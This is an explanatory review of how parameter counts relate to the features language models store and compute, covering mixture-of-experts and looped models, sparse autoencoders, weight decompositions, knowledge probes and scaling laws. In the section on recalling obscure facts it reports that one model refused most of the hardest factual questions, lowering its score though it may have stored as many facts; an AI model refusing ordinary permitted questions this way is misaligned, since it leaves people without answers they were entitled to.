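The total parameter count is the natural choice for estimating how many features the model computes across all inputs. Different inputs use different experts, so the active parameter count leaves out most of what the model can do. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) illustrates this with small networks. Of 1,000 experts, 138 each represented two features without superposition. On average, such an expert handled about 10 per cent of all inputs, but 96 per cent of those in which its own features were the only active ones. The active count is more relevant to how many features the model can compute for a single token.

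### The same weights used several times

Looped models pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly, so they do more computation for each token without having more weights. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a family of looped models called Ouro, which apply their layers up to four times.

The researchers tested whether looping increases storage by repeating Allen-Zhu and Li's biography test on models with 1 million to 40 million parameters. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they used their layers once or four times. An estimate of stored facts should therefore count each weight once, however often the model uses it.

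Looping made a large difference to a task that requires little knowledge but many steps. The models had to evaluate expressions such as (a × b) + c, using arithmetic that wraps around at 23, without writing down intermediate results. The table gives their accuracy on the longest expressions in the best of three training runs.

| Distinct layers | Times used | 10 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
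| 2 | 1 | 21.5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 98.1% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 75.4% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 97.9% | 92.2% |
| 6 | 1 | 84.7% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 2 | 93.4% | 35.1% |
| 12 | 1 | 93.6% | 34.8% |

All the looped models do as much computation per token as the ordinary 12-layer model. On the hardest expressions, a model that used three layers four times was far more accurate than the ordinary model, which has four times as many weights. Since the same arithmetic rules apply at every step, a looped model can learn them once, while an ordinary model may have to learn them separately in several layers. In another experiment, looped models needed fewer examples to learn to answer questions that combine three facts, such as who taught a colleague of someone's instructor.

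Evidence from MMLU, a broader multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, is less clear. When the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model ran its layers four times instead of once, its score rose from 31 to 79 per cent in elementary mathematics but only from 36 to 39 per cent in global facts. Zhu and colleagues take this as support for a division between reasoning and knowledge. Other subjects fit the division poorly. The score rose from 44 to 82 per cent in high-school geography but only from 27 to 36 per cent in abstract algebra. The model was also trained with four passes, so stopping after one may have made it worse at recalling facts as well as at reasoning.

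Looped Ouro models with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters match ordinary models with 4 billion and 8 billion on most benchmarks, but the ordinary models were trained differently. When both kinds were trained on the same text, ordinary models with separate weights for every layer did better than looped models of equal depth. Looped models that made four passes through their layers scored 2.5 to 4 percentage points lower on average over six benchmarks. The extra weights therefore helped, though less than their number would suggest.

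Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, expressed the value of looping as an effective parameter count. They trained 116 models and compared how well they predicted text. If a model uses some of its weights once and the others r times, its effective count is

(weights used once) + r^0.46 × (weights used r times).

An exponent of 1 would mean that reusing a weight is as good as adding a new one, and an exponent of 0 would mean that reuse adds nothing. At the measured exponent, a weight used four times is worth about 1.9 weights, and one used eight times is worth about 2.6. A looped model with 410 million parameters predicted text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion. The exponent fell to 0.38 with a training method that saves compute by correcting only the last few passes, and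 rose to 0.65 with extra connections between passes.

Looping also makes the number of features harder to define, because the same weights can compute new intermediate results on each pass. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, a looped transformer with fixed weights can find every pair of items connected by a chain of facts. The number of passes it needs grows only as the logarithm of the longest chain's length. If each connected pair counts as a feature, looping lets the model compute many more features without any additional parameters. But specifying these results takes no additional bits, as with the layer that computes every pairwise AND.

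### Which count to use

In a dense model that uses each weight once per token, the nominal, nonzero and active parameter counts are nearly the same. In other models they can differ by a factor of several, and the right one to use depends on what is being estimated. None of these counts is enough to predict how well a model reasons, which also depends on the training text and on how the model reuses its weights.

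| Model | Quantity to estimate | Count to use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, at least 8 bits per weight | Capacity for stored facts | Nominal parameters | A billion 8-bit or 16-bit weights both count as a billion |
| Dense, fewer than 8 bits | Upper limit on stored information | Total bits | A billion 2-bit weights hold at most 2 billion bits |
| Dense, fewer than 8 bits | Skill at predicting text | Nominal parameters times a measured multiplier | A billion 2-bit weights are worth about 700 million |
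| Pruned | Upper limit on stored information | Total bits: nonzero weights plus their positions | 250 million 16-bit weights left out of a billion hold at most 4.8 billion bits |
| Mixture of experts | Knowledge, or features over all inputs | Nominal parameters, including every expert | 47 billion for Mixtral |
| Mixture of experts | Computation for one token | Active parameters | 13 billion for Mixtral |
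| Looped | Knowledge | Nominal parameters, each counted once | 410 million in the example from Schwethelm and colleagues |
| Looped | Computation for one token | Active parameters, counted at every use | About a billion in the same example |

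## Attempts to count the features of trained language models

Testing the estimator requires the right parameter count and the number of features in a trained language model. Nobody knows how to measure the number of features directly. Most published totals come from sparse autoencoders. These totals run into the millions, but they depend heavily on choices that the researchers made before training the autoencoders.

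### How a sparse autoencoder gives a total

A sparse autoencoder usually works on the activations of a single layer. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the version that OpenAI applied to GPT-4 in 2024:

1. For each entry in a long list of directions, the autoencoder computes a score, which is a weighted sum of the layer's activations.
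2. It keeps a fixed number of the highest scores, such as 32, and sets the rest to zero.
3. It multiplies each remaining score by its entry's direction and adds up the results.

Training adjusts the weights and directions to bring this sum as close as possible to the original activations. If an entry is active mainly on French text, researchers label it as a feature for French. The feature count is the number of entries in use. Gao and colleagues leave out entries that have not been active in 10 million tokens, which they call dead.

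The first very large lists of features date from 2024. Anthropic trained autoencoders on a middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had 34 million entries, of which only 12 million were alive. Some responded to security flaws in computer code or to deception. Shi and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers expected this list to be orders of magnitude short of everything the model represents. OpenAI's list for GPT-4 had 16 million entries, of which only 7 per cent were dead, leaving about 15 million alive.

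These totals don't give a number of features per parameter, because neither company published its model's parameter count and each list covers only one layer. But Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family. With 32 entries active at once, larger models needed longer lists to reach the same reconstruction error, and the error fell more slowly as the lists grew. This is consistent with larger models having more features, but it would also happen if they only had more features active at once, since 32 entries would then leave more out.

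Later projects covered more layers and more models. In 2025 Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million entries on an 18-layer model. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing the same activations. Each entry of a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of several layers. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes lists of features that researchers at Alibaba released in 2026 for three Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. Similar collections include Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope.

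### The length of the list

He et al. trained autoencoders at three places in each of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, with either about 16,000 or about 65,000 entries in each autoencoder's list. The short lists add up to about 1.4 million entries and the long ones to about 5.5 million, so the same model has about one entry per 1,200 parameters or one per 300, depending on the length of the lists. Both totals count many features more than once, because activations carry over from one layer to the next.

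The count still depends on the transcoder's size when dead entries are left out. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 entries on one small model, and the number of live entries grew almost in proportion to the total number of entries.

One might hope that the reconstruction error would stop falling once the list contained every feature. Gao and colleagues found no such point. Their formula for GPT-4, with 32 active entries, works out at

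unexplained share = 1.49 × M^(−0.163) + 0.20,

where M is the number of entries. Doubling the list always reduces the first term by about 11 per cent, whether it has a hundred thousand entries or ten million. At 16 million entries, the formula gives an unexplained share of about 30 per cent. Lower error is not even always a sign of a better list. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely long one could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active entry, by having a separate direction for each possible activation, and would reveal nothing about the model's structure.

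### One feature in many entries

Longer lists often replace a broad entry with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. The new entries may correspond to real distinctions in the model, but splitting also happens when there are none. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two features, each a cluster of points in 100 dimensions. A list of 1,000 random directions scored better than the best list of two on the usual training objective, which combines reconstruction error with a penalty for active entries. The extra entries could only describe chance variation within the clusters.

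Makelov and colleagues also found splitting in GPT-2 small. Whether a name came first or second in a sentence was a single binary property, but it was spread over at least ten entries. Each entry was active on a small set of sentences with no obvious common meaning, and the sets mostly didn't overlap.

The limit on active entries also encourages entries for combinations of features. A list with an entry for French texts about football can describe such a text with one active entry instead of two. In the earlier example of 1,000 topics and 100 languages, an autoencoder could list up to 100,000 combinations even if the model had only 1,100 features and a rule for combining them. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a list for GPT-2. The second autoencoder explained 55 per cent of the variance with only 2,304 entries,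 about four of them active for each direction. But longer lists contain some new information. When the researchers added the most unfamiliar entries from a longer list to a shorter one, the reconstruction error fell by about 10 per cent.

An entry can also miss examples of its own feature. In Gemma 2 2B, an entry for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", because the entry for "short" also included the S direction. This effect, called absorption, lowers the penalty by using one active entry instead of two, without changing the reconstruction. In tests on first letters, it affected up to about 35 per cent of cases. Absorption need not change the total, but it makes it harder to check an entry against the feature it supposedly represents. Short lists instead merge features that often occur together.

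Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder's dictionary entries match real features. In one test with known features, an autoencoder explained 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 true directions. With differently generated data and another rule for matching directions, recovery was almost complete.

### Curved features

Some features have values that form a curve. GPT-2 small, for example, represents the days of the week as points around a circle. Two numbers can specify a position on the circle, but an autoencoder may use many entries, each covering a short arc.

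Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied how many entries an autoencoder can use for such a feature, called a feature manifold. When they trained autoencoders on points from a single circle, the loss kept falling slightly until the list had dozens of entries. A real autoencoder has to divide its entries among many features. It can repeatedly add entries for a common circle instead of representing new, rare features, because each extra entry for the circle reduces the error a little on many inputs, while an entry for a rare feature reduces it a lot on very few.

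In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and the error on a curved feature with n entries is proportional to n^(−β). If β is smaller than α, the curve absorbs a growing share of the list, and the number of features found grows only as

M^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, a list ten times as long finds only about 5.4 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a list of 100 million entries found only 3 million features, because the other 97 million entries all represented that curved feature.

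Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real autoencoders behave this way, since nobody knows α or β for a language model. The answer depends on the shape of the features. When the artificial features varied in strength as well as in position, the loss levelled off early and additional entries helped little. But Bhalla and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary in Llama 3.1 8B, where autoencoders spread curved features over many more entries than the curves had dimensions. For calendar years, most of the lists had some entries for particular decades and others for particular final digits.

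### What the lists leave out

Splitting and curved features inflate the totals, but the lists may also miss features. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute. In Anthropic's 10-million-entry transcoder, 39 per cent of the strength-weighted influence from input to output passed through the part the entries did not explain.

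A longer list would recover some of what is missing. But the constant 0.20 in the formula above implies that a list with 32 active entries, whatever its length, would leave about a fifth of the variance in GPT-4's activations unexplained. Gao and colleagues suggest that this remainder could be noise or some other kind of structure.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the unexplained part, or error, in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using published lists for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear function of the original activations predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the list. In the middle layers, the unpredicted part of the error stayed roughly constant as the lists grew, if the number of active entries was fixed. Longer lists also did badly on mostly the same tokens as shorter ones. Autoencoders trained on the unpredicted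 part did worse than those trained on the predicted part, and their entries were harder to interpret, so the unpredicted part probably contains fewer ordinary features that a longer list would find.

Some of these errors raise the total and others lower it, so the number of features in that layer of GPT-4 could be higher or lower than the 15 million live entries.

### Counting components of the weights

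Bushnaq and colleagues decompose a model's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of components, each reading one input direction and writing one output direction. For every token, a separate network estimates which components the model needs. Training then removes the others, wholly or partly, and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. Some removals are random, and others are chosen to change the output as much as possible.

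This requirement discourages splitting one component into many near-copies, each marked as necessary only for its own kind of text. If only some of the unnecessary copies were removed, the other unnecessary ones would still add their outputs and make the result wrong.

The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside its embedding table. They allowed 38,912 components, but training used only 9,972, or about one for every 2,800 decomposed parameters. An average token needed 205 components.

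When the researchers allowed eight times as many components, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This range is below 9,972 because they used a different threshold, counting only components that were active at least once per million tokens. With this threshold, there is about one component per 4,000 parameters. The count is stable enough to serve as a measurement, but it depends on how "in use" is defined.

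The model's performance with different sets of components shows that the decomposition is also incomplete. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it first predicted text that well.

| Components kept for each token | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary ones, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
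| Only those with some estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The outputs also changed drastically when the researchers searched longer for damaging removals than they had in training. They note that complete resistance to such removals would not necessarily be desirable.

It is unclear from a single model whether the number of components would scale with parameter count in larger models. The model has 24 decomposed tables, each with a smaller dimension of 768, so 18,432 components of this form are enough to reproduce them exactly. The model uses 9,972, about half that number. If the proportion were the same in wider models, the number of components would grow with the width, like the neuron count, rather than with the number of parameters.

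Larger models have so far been difficult to decompose. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested decompositions by having a language model pick out the one example that did not belong to a component. Bushnaq and colleagues' method, applied to one weight table in Gemma 2 2B, scored 0.20, no better than guessing. Cao and colleagues' own method, which ties each component to a feature in the activations much as a sparse autoencoder would, scored 0.62 and also worked on Qwen3-8B. But they decomposed only one table in each model. They also set the number of components themselves, at 36,864 for both, as researchers do with autoencoders, so that figure does not measure how many features either model computes.

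### Circuits made of neurons

If individual neurons were good units for describing a model's computation, researchers would not need to learn a list of features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The model had to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like does". The researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of neurons such that the model still chooses correctly when every other neuron's activation is fixed at its average, but loses that ability when only the circuit's neurons are fixed in the same way.

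A circuit of about 200 neurons in the feed-forward layers came close to meeting both conditions and was as small as the circuits the researchers built from autoencoder entries. Earlier studies had found neurons much less suitable, partly because those studies used the combined outputs of feed-forward layers instead of the activations of individual neurons. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times as large. A more accurate way of estimating each neuron's importance removed most of the remaining difference. In another task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

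Despite these results, a model may have more features than neurons, because a neuron in the circuit for verbs may also take part in many other tasks. Adler and Shavit's network computes a million ANDs with 80,000 neurons, and each AND uses only about 20 of them, so small circuits are compatible with extensive superposition. To count features, researchers would have to find the circuits for a great many behaviours and measure how much they overlap.

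### What a fair count would need

Shi and colleagues conclude that the question of how many features a model has must be split into several questions before it can be answered. They distinguish the number of features that a layer can represent, the number that one readout method can recover together, the number that a network can compute, and the number that an autoencoder lists, which they call a training choice. Adler and Shavit's limit applies only to computed features, so comparing parameter count with the length of an autoencoder's list does not test whether parameter count estimates how many features a network computes.

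To count readable features, Shi and colleagues propose first fixing the list of candidate features, the place in the network, the type of readout, the acceptable error and the test inputs, then dividing the number of features that pass by the width of the layer. They found no such measurement for any trained network. One difficulty is that the candidates must be known beforehand, which is easiest in board games. On a chess-playing model, autoencoders scored 0.48 for recovering known facts about the board, while readouts trained on those facts scored 0.98 from the same activations.

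Counting computed features requires a stricter criterion than whether a property can be read from a model's activations, because the model may never use that property. Researchers would have to decide in advance when two similar features count as one, then change each feature and check that the output changes by some minimum amount while unrelated behaviour stays the same. They would also need controls, such as applying the same procedure to a model with random weights, since some tests give high scores even to autoencoders with random directions.

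Researchers would then have to apply the same criterion to models of several sizes, trained on the same text. The candidate list must also be long enough that even the largest model fails on part of it, or the count will stop growing only because the list has run out. Decomposing the weights needs no candidate list, and Bushnaq and colleagues' model would be a natural starting point. If researchers doubled all its widths and left the thresholds unchanged, finding 13,000 to 14,000 components in use would suggest that the number of components grows in proportion to neuron count, while finding 26,000 to 28,000 would suggest that it grows in proportion to parameter count.

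## Comparisons across language models of different sizes

Nobody has yet used a single criterion to count features in models of several sizes. Researchers have instead compared models by things that are easier to measure, such as how many obscure facts a model can recall, how well it predicts text and how many items in a prompt it can keep apart. Parameter count predicts all of these to some extent, but models with the same number of parameters can differ widely.

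### Recalling obscure facts

The companies behind the leading closed models do not publish the models' parameter counts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which first appeared in April 2026, Bojie Li of Pine AI tried to infer these counts from the models' factual knowledge. A model has to store facts that it cannot work out from others, such as the year a small museum opened, and each parameter holds only a few bits.

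The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of increasing obscurity. Many ask for founding years. Others ask for the research field of a little-known computer scientist, along with a related work or institution. Six reference models of increasing size determine the tiers. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. The last tier contains questions that all six models get wrong. In the revised version of the paper, a model's score is its percentage of correct answers, averaged over the tiers.

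Bojie Li calibrated the test on 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. With P in billions, the fitted line works out at

score = 24 + 15.9 log₁₀ P.

Size explains 91 per cent of the variance in the scores. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the rest, the median error was a factor of 1.48. The 90 per cent range for a new model runs from about a third to about three times the estimate.

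The slope of this line partly reflects how Li sorted the questions. Ideally, the smallest reference model, with half a billion parameters, would answer the questions in one of the seven tiers, and the fifth, with about a trillion, would answer those in five. Accuracy would then rise 57 percentage points over a 2,000-fold increase in size, or about 17 points per tenfold increase, which is close to the measured 15.9. A different set of reference models could have produced a different slope. The other open models played no part in the sorting and still lie near the same line, which is more informative than the slope itself.

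Some models score very differently from what their parameter counts would predict. Nemotron-70B scored like a model with 490 billion parameters, and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, scored like one with 18 billion. A likely cause is the training models receive after learning to predict text, which affects how readily they answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 per cent of the fifth-tier questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 per cent. Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower overall, although it may well have stored as many facts.

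The training text also affects which facts a model can recall. Models were better at giving the founding years of journals than those of similarly prominent towns. Bojie Li attributes this to how often texts state each kind of fact.

### A disputed estimate

The first version of the paper attracted attention for its estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis and found two main problems.

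That version deducted marks for wrong answers. The text stated that a tier's score could be negative, but the code replaced negative scores with zero. This helped small models most, because they guess wrongly more often. Scores therefore rose more slowly with size, and a high score led to a much larger size estimate. In addition, 131 questions were ambiguous or had incorrect reference answers. Some asked about a researcher who shared a name with others.

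| Analysis | Estimate for GPT-5.5 (trillions of parameters) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 9.7 | 3.2–29 |
| Corrected by Sturb and LawrenceC | 1.5 | 0.26–8.3 |
| Revised version | 4.7 | 1.5–15 |

Sturb and LawrenceC warned against relying on their own figure, which they took as evidence that the method is sensitive to small choices. Bojie Li replied that AI agents had generated the paper and its code in about four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. The revised version leaves out 89 faulty questions and no longer deducts marks for wrong answers.

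The number of stored facts should be the easiest quantity to estimate from parameter count, because experiments have measured how many bits a parameter can store. But for open models, estimates that convert between parameters and recalled facts are off by about a factor of three in either direction. An estimate of the number of computed features would be even less certain.

### Loss and the width of a model

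Larger models also predict text better, and superposition may explain why. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore studied small networks that store features of different frequencies. A network with weak superposition represents only the most frequent features, and its loss comes from the ones it leaves out, while a network with strong superposition represents every feature and its loss comes from interference between them.

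Random directions in a layer of n neurons have an average squared overlap of 1/n. With strong superposition, the loss is therefore inversely proportional to width for a wide range of feature frequencies. In open language models, the part of the loss that depends on width falls as n to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1.

This result is weak evidence of how many features a model has. Once features far outnumber neurons, adding more features hardly changes the average squared overlap, so the loss would fall in the same way with a million features or a billion. In the theory, a wider model also represents the same features with less interference, so parameter count could grow a hundredfold while the number of features stayed constant.

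Turning a law about width into one about parameters requires an assumption about the model's shape. A transformer with ℓ layers of width n has about 12n²ℓ parameters, not counting its embedding table. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, write the loss as

loss = c₁/n + c₂/ℓ + c₃/D^(1/3) + L₀,

where D is the amount of training text, L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other constants depend on the model family and the data. If larger models keep the same ratio of width to depth, n and ℓ both grow as P^(1/3). The first two terms then combine into a single term that falls as P^(−1/3). If only the width grows, n increases as √P and the first term falls faster, as P^(−1/2), but the depth term does not fall at all.

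In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) tested the separate terms for width and depth on about 200 results from Chinchilla, a family of models that vary in size and amount of training text. They found an exponent of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. They attribute the depth exponent to most middle layers doing similar work. If each of ℓ layers makes an independent error in the same estimate, averaging the estimates leaves a squared error proportional to 1/ℓ.

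In support of this, they found that the middle layers of several models change the activations by similar small amounts, with little correlation between one change and the next. On this account, extra layers mostly make existing computations more accurate, so they add parameters without adding many features. The evidence is indirect, because a small change to the activations could still contain a new feature.

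Comparisons between models of different shapes better support using parameter count, at least for predicting loss. Liu and Gore estimate that the best width for a Chinchilla model is about 64 times its number of layers. But any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the avoidable part of the loss by at most about 5 per cent. For the same number of parameters, a model at the upper end of this range is about twice as wide as one at the lower end and has less than a quarter as many layers. It therefore has about half as many neurons, but it predicts text about equally well.

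### What the loss implies about feature counts

A rival explanation links the same loss curves to the number of features. In this account, models learn the most frequent features or skills first, and the loss comes from the rare ones they have not yet learned. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), then the features missing from a model that has learned the first M contribute a loss proportional to M^(−α). For this loss to fall as P^(−1/3), M must grow as P^(1/(3α)).

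| Source of the loss | Growth in the number of features when P grows tenfold |
|---|---|
| Interference between features that every model represents | None |
| Missing features, α = 1 | 2.2 times |
| Missing features, α = 1/2 | 4.6 times |
| Missing features, α = 1/3 | 10 times |

All four rows produce the same relation between loss and parameters, but the feature count is proportional to the parameter count only in the last row. α would have to be measured separately.

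Liu and Gore favour the interference explanation, as a hypothesis, because similar exponents fit several model families, while the exponents should depend on the data if frequencies were the explanation. They also suggest that both explanations may be correct at different stages of training, since frequencies in language would produce the slower improvement seen early on.

### Keeping items apart in a prompt

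Parameter count also predicts how many temporary associations a model can handle. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models a list assigning a one-word task to each of several entities, then asked for one entity's task. They defined a model's capacity as the number of entity-task pairs at which its accuracy fell to halfway between its single-pair accuracy and chance.

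For 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew roughly as P^0.82, where P is the parameter count, with an interval of 0.67 to 1.25 for the exponent. The fitted line gives a capacity of about 11 pairs at a billion parameters. A tenfold increase in parameters multiplies capacity by 6.6, or by 4.7 to 18 across the exponent's interval.

The interval includes 1, so capacity could be proportional to parameter count. In models of the same shape, the total number of neurons grows as nℓ, or P^(2/3), so capacity proportional to the number of neurons would give an exponent of 0.667. The interval barely excludes this, since its lower end is 0.674. With only four model families in the fit, that difference is too small to decide between the two counts.

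The relation also failed to appear in one family of larger models. In a coarser test of 30 models, Ravulapalli and Chadha recorded the first number of pairs at which accuracy fell below the halfway point:

| Pythia model | Pairs | Qwen2.5 model | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 3 | 0.5 billion | 3 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 1.5 billion | 10 |
| 2.8 billion | 6 | 3 billion | 24 (highest value tested) |
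| 6.9 billion | 4 | 7 billion | 16 |
| 12 billion | 4 | | |

A 29-fold increase in size made almost no difference in Pythia, an older model family. Models with training methods from before 2023 had a median of 3 pairs and newer ones had a median of 16, although the two groups overlapped. Among models with up to 3 billion parameters, training method had no clear effect after adjusting for size, but only three of those models were recent.

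The number of pairs is far from a count of the model's features. The pairs exist only in the prompt, and a model can use the same weights to look up any of them, so its parameters do not have to specify each one. If anything, the test is closer to measuring k, the number of features that can be active at once, than the number a model can compute over all inputs. The latter includes features that are inactive on a given prompt, such as one that detects French text when the prompt contains no French.

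Wrong answers also don't show how many pairs the model represented. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that a model would produce the same results whether it lost some of the pairs or kept them all but sometimes failed to retrieve the right one. Unrelated text between the list and the question lowered accuracy even when the model had only one pair to remember.

### Models of the same size

Two models with equal parameter counts can perform very differently if one has trained on more text. In Liu and Gore's formula, the terms for model size and training text are equal when a model achieves the lowest loss for its training compute. From that point, ten times as much text lowers the loss by the same amount as ten times as many parameters. More training can therefore give a model the same loss as one ten times its size, but its maximum storage remains smaller.

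Newer models also tend to do better than older ones of the same size. According to the "densing law" that Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024, the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves roughly every 3.5 months. Bojie Li checked this against published scores by estimating how much open models improved per month at a fixed size:

| Test | Models | Gain per month (percentage points) |
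|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

In the same analysis, scores at a fixed model size rose by about 24 points in a year on the science test but hardly at all on short factual questions. The result was similar on Li's own questions, where scores across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 rose by 0.13 points a month at a fixed size (95 per cent range −0.04 to 0.33). The densing law would predict a rise of 1.29 points a month.

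Sturb and LawrenceC repeated an earlier version of this analysis, allowing separately for each company and model family, and again found no clear improvement in recalling rare facts. They are more doubtful about the densing law itself. Xiao and colleagues calibrated it with very small models of their own, and recent small models may simply have received more training compute. Familiar tests can also end up in training data, which would raise scores without a matching gain in ability.

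If ability on these tests depends on the features a model computes, newer models compute either more features per parameter or more useful ones. The scores are consistent with either. The right ratio of features to parameters, such as one per hundred, might therefore differ for each generation of models.

### Comparing models with 10 and 100 billion parameters

The table compares two hypothetical dense models with 10 billion and 100 billion parameters, the same shape and the same training text. It combines the results above with a storage rate of 2 bits per parameter and Adler and Shavit's counting formula. The figures for pairs in a prompt are extrapolated far beyond the models used in the fit.

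| Quantity | 10 billion | 100 billion | Larger divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width, if it is 64 times the depth | 3,800 | 8,100 | 2.2 |
| Capacity for stored facts | 20 billion bits | 200 billion bits | 10 |
| Score on Bojie Li's questions | 40% | 56% | 1.4 |
| Size-dependent part of the loss | 1 (reference) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Pairs kept apart in a prompt | 70 | 480 | 6.6 |
| Limit on pairwise ANDs, in a chosen order | 0.7 billion | 6.4 billion | 9 |
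| Features computed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The inference about stored facts is the safest. The larger model can hold about ten times as many, and it will probably recall more obscure facts if its training text contained them often enough. Its score is only 1.4 times as high because the test weights every tier equally, even though there are far more obscure facts than famous ones. If scores vary around the fitted line as much as the 90 per cent range suggests, the smaller of two unrelated models would outscore the larger in about one comparison in a hundred. If the difference in size were only twofold, it would do so in about one in four.

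Comparing the abilities of two models requires more information than their parameter counts. If both were trained on the same text with the same methods, the larger model should predict text better and will usually do better on tests. A smaller model may match a larger one if it is newer. At the rate given by the densing law, a 10-billion-parameter model would match a 100-billion-parameter one from about a year earlier. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a slower example, in which a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023 on general tests.

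The comparison supports only the conclusion that the limit on the number of computed features is about nine times as high for the larger model. Both models could compute nearly the same number of features if the larger one mainly computes the same ones more accurately.
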